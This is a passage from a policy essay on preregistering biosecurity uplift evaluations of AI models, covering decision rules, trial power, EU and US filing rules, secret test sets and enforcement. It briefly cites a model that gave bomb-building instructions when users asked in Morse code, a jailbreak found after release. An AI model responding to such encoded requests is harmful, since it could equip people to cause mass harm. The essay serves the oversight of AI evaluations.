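Neither rule involves misreading the data, but only Rule B is precautionary. A company that wanted to release the model could cite Rule A, and a critic could cite Rule B. Unless the company had filed its rule with the regulator before the results came in, nobody could show which rule had been in force.

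A trial of this size is too small for either rule to work well. Under Rule A, a model that doubled the odds of success would go unflagged 64% of the time. Under Rule B, by a rough calculation, a model that gave no help would be cleared only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 460 people in each group, six times as many as the trial had. A developer that worked this out before filing might choose easier tasks, a larger trial or a different limit.

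The verdict under Rule B also depends on where the limit is set. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a fivefold increase could be the smallest effect worth worrying about, and the trial easily rules that out. With a limit of 2.5, the verdict would depend on the analysis. The primary result has an upper bound of 2.62 and would fail, but the team's post hoc model has an upper bound of 2.35 for the same core tasks and would pass. So a filing needs to specify the analysis and the confidence level as well as the limit.

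Ratios cause another difficulty when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If 2% of novices could do a task unaided, a control group of 76 would contain no successes about one time in five. A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, which warrants the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if novices can't do the task unaided, but here the control group could have had no successes by chance. A filing could avoid the problem by also setting a minimum difference in percentage points.

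### What the law already requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a framework that sorts each major risk into tiers by what a model can do. For biology, the tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the model's current level, and the company must allow a safety margin.

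The company must approve this framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls under the Act's rules on systemic risk. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The test results go into a separate Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. The report must include all the relevant results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also justify its decision to go ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is much like the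 minimum in STREAM's criterion 6(ii), and in both cases the company can write the conditions after testing.

The AI Office may well have a company's risk tiers on file before the company tests a model. But the filing deadlines are counted from the framework's approval and the model's release, and the company may update its framework in between. After a worrying result, it could redefine a tier and still approve the new version two weeks before release. The company would have to record the change, the date and the reason in a changelog, but this would help the AI Office only if the office also knew when testing had begun.

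Companies that don't sign the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means and report those measures to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can include in an ordinary model report.

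The state government receives less than the EU's AI Office does. Companies send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state must restrict access to these summaries, and its public records law doesn't apply to them.

If a company materially changes its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could apparently raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 10 June and publish the change on 1 July. In the three weeks after the release, readers might compare the model report with a threshold the company had already abandoned.

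New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model, according to the wording reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A law firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says that a model report satisfies New York's requirement too. It adds that large developers must send summaries of certain risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

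The amendments removed the provision closest to prior filing. Developers must still publish safety plans, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they no longer have to do so before releasing a model. The new office can write rules to implement the Act, which might let it ask for documents earlier.

Both states therefore let developers write their own thresholds and choose their own tests. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. A federal executive order on AI, no longer in force, also did not require companies to run specific evaluations or report particular capabilities, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

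### Trial runs before the filing

A developer could run a test privately, look at the result and then file a plan that fits it. Clinical investigators can do something similar by registering late, but they wait months for their data, whereas a developer can run a benchmark in hours. Because a model tends to score about the same each time, a developer that has tried five benchmarks knows which ones are likely to give the result it wants and can file only those. A trial as long and as large as Active Site's is much harder to run secretly beforehand.

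Requiring developers to list every earlier run in the filing is more practical than banning early runs. A ban wouldn't work because researchers need pilots to find faults in a test, and the European Commission's Code asks companies to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's development. A developer that left runs out of the filing would be making a false statement to a government body, which is riskier than choosing a convenient benchmark. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* makes a similar argument about restricted research. Once registration is compulsory, a violation means either that the authorities misclassified the project or that someone evaded registration, which is hard to do by accident.

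An institute could also keep some of its tests secret so that developers can't rehearse them. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology benchmark that OpenAI used to test o3, withholds some sets of tasks from everyone. It regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on the tasks it has shared, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on individual questions.

Filing the protocol and thresholds before the training run would be an even stronger check, because the developer could not try the tests on the model first. But the developer would already have results from the previous model, and a plan written that early would probably need more amendments.

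### Limits that no model could cross

Lodging a rule doesn't make it strict. Suppose a developer promised to act if AI doubled the success rate at growing cells, one of Active Site's core tasks. Since 55% of the group without AI succeeded, doubling that rate would mean an impossible 110%, so every model would pass.

A reviewer who saw the rule before the tests could catch this kind of mistake, which is a good reason for the institute to review filings as well as store them. If several companies filed, the institute could also notice if one had set its limit far above the others'. If it published the limits, outside biologists could object to them before there were any results.

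Regulators could also set the thresholds themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to specify the uplift ratios that would trigger a mandatory review. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) considers whether future regulation should let developers set their own thresholds, as in California, or require specific safeguards at designated levels of risk. It also suggests that China admit generative AI to its registry only after it passes tests for dangerous capabilities.

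Having the government set the limit would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but officials would still have to justify the number, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too limited to do so. Until the evidence improves, it seems more realistic for each developer to propose a limit and defend it to a reviewer before testing.

### Tests that may miss the danger

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced AI as still in its early stages, and warns that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. A protocol lodged with a regulator before testing would have included a Morse code test only if someone had already thought of it.

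A plan that stopped developers from acting on surprises would make people less safe. Agreed measures can also lose their value for reasons unrelated to the result, as triglycerides did in the ANCHOR trial. The amendment rules could therefore make it easier to add safeguards than to clear a model. A developer could add safeguards in response to any finding, planned or not. To clear a model using an unplanned analysis, it would have to label the analysis post hoc and persuade the reviewer. Drug trials already work somewhat like this, since investigators wouldn't ignore unexpected deaths just because the protocol didn't mention them.

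The Los Alamos researchers would probably still object that a detailed record of people's mistakes is more useful than a significance test. A developer can file a protocol and also keep such a record. The Code calls for open-ended testing alongside planned evaluations, and a decision rule can give weight to expert judgement, as long as the developer names the experts and the question they will answer before they see the results.

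### Days to test a model

A member of Active Site's team, writing for METR, says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. A review as slow as the FDA's special protocol assessment could outlast the testing period.

Most of a filing doesn't depend on the model, so a developer could lodge its tests, exclusions and decision rule months ahead, have them reviewed once, and add the model version and elicitation details shortly before testing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automating the first screening of research plans. Software could check that a filing was complete and dated, though an expert would probably still have to judge whether its threshold was too lax.

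Laboratory trials are too slow for this timetable even if the plan arrives early, so METR's author wants them run separately. Companies could state beforehand how each result would change the safeguards on models they had already released. He points out that this works only if a company can tighten those safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Once a company has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies, so for those models the trial would have to come before the release.

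Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of trials. Researchers would use past studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, forecast each new model's uplift from its scores, and run a human trial only if the forecast passed a preset limit. They would currently have little data to work with, because only one of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list released its data.

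### Few staff and small fines

The FDA's record on trial reporting is discouraging, since it has enforced the law mostly by sending letters. AISI and CAISI are in a weaker position because they aren't regulators and work with developers largely by agreement.

Regulators can enforce the American state laws, but the fines are modest. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company must earn more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer under the law, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any large developer. The same briefing reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU has stronger powers. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information or access to a model, or have a model recalled,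 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The workload would be small, since the institute would cover perhaps a dozen developers, while ClinicalTrials.gov lists hundreds of thousands of trials. A few officials could store the filings, but reviewing them would require biologists and statisticians.

A missing filing would also be easy to notice. An auditor may need hours to find a switched outcome in a trial article, but everyone knows when a leading developer releases a model, so the institute could publish a list of releases without filings. That publicity might persuade companies that depend on public trust to file. Even without fines, FDA letters seem to get most trial sponsors to comply.

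Regulators can also change what they will accept, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab on a measure other than the planned primary outcome. If an institute agreed to relax a developer's rule, the public record should include the decision and the reason.

### Plans that outsiders can't read

The *COMPare* team could challenge 58 trial articles because it had public plans to compare them with. Under the secure track, only "bona-fide auditors" would see the plans, and someone would have to decide who qualified. If the institute and the developer got on well, they might overlook a change that an outsider would have questioned.

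Some parts of a plan have to stay secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. But much of a plan is harmless to publish. Active Site published its preregistration, analysis plan and code after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had considered the risks. An attacker would learn little from a sample size, a confidence level or a limit of 2, which are the details readers most need. The developer could keep the exact prompts and the dangerous test questions in a sealed annex.

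The institute could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code calculated from the file that would change if even one word of the file changed. If the annex later became public, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the version the developer had lodged. Until then, outsiders would have to trust whoever compared the annex with the results.

SecureBio's rules for its own assessments would suit that person fairly well. It controls its own analysis and publishes its own reports. Developers see the reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It discloses whether the developer paid for the work, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Payment from a developer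 could still make an assessor reluctant to offend it, so it would be better for the institute to choose and pay the assessor.

The public summary could be short. Suppose a developer had lodged Rule B before a trial like Active Site's. The summary might report that the developer filed the rule on 1 June and began the trial on 26 June. It might add that, after the trial ended but before unblinding, the developer lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce. Finally, it might report that the assessor confirmed the trial had not ruled out a doubling of the success rate, so the developer kept its stronger safeguards.
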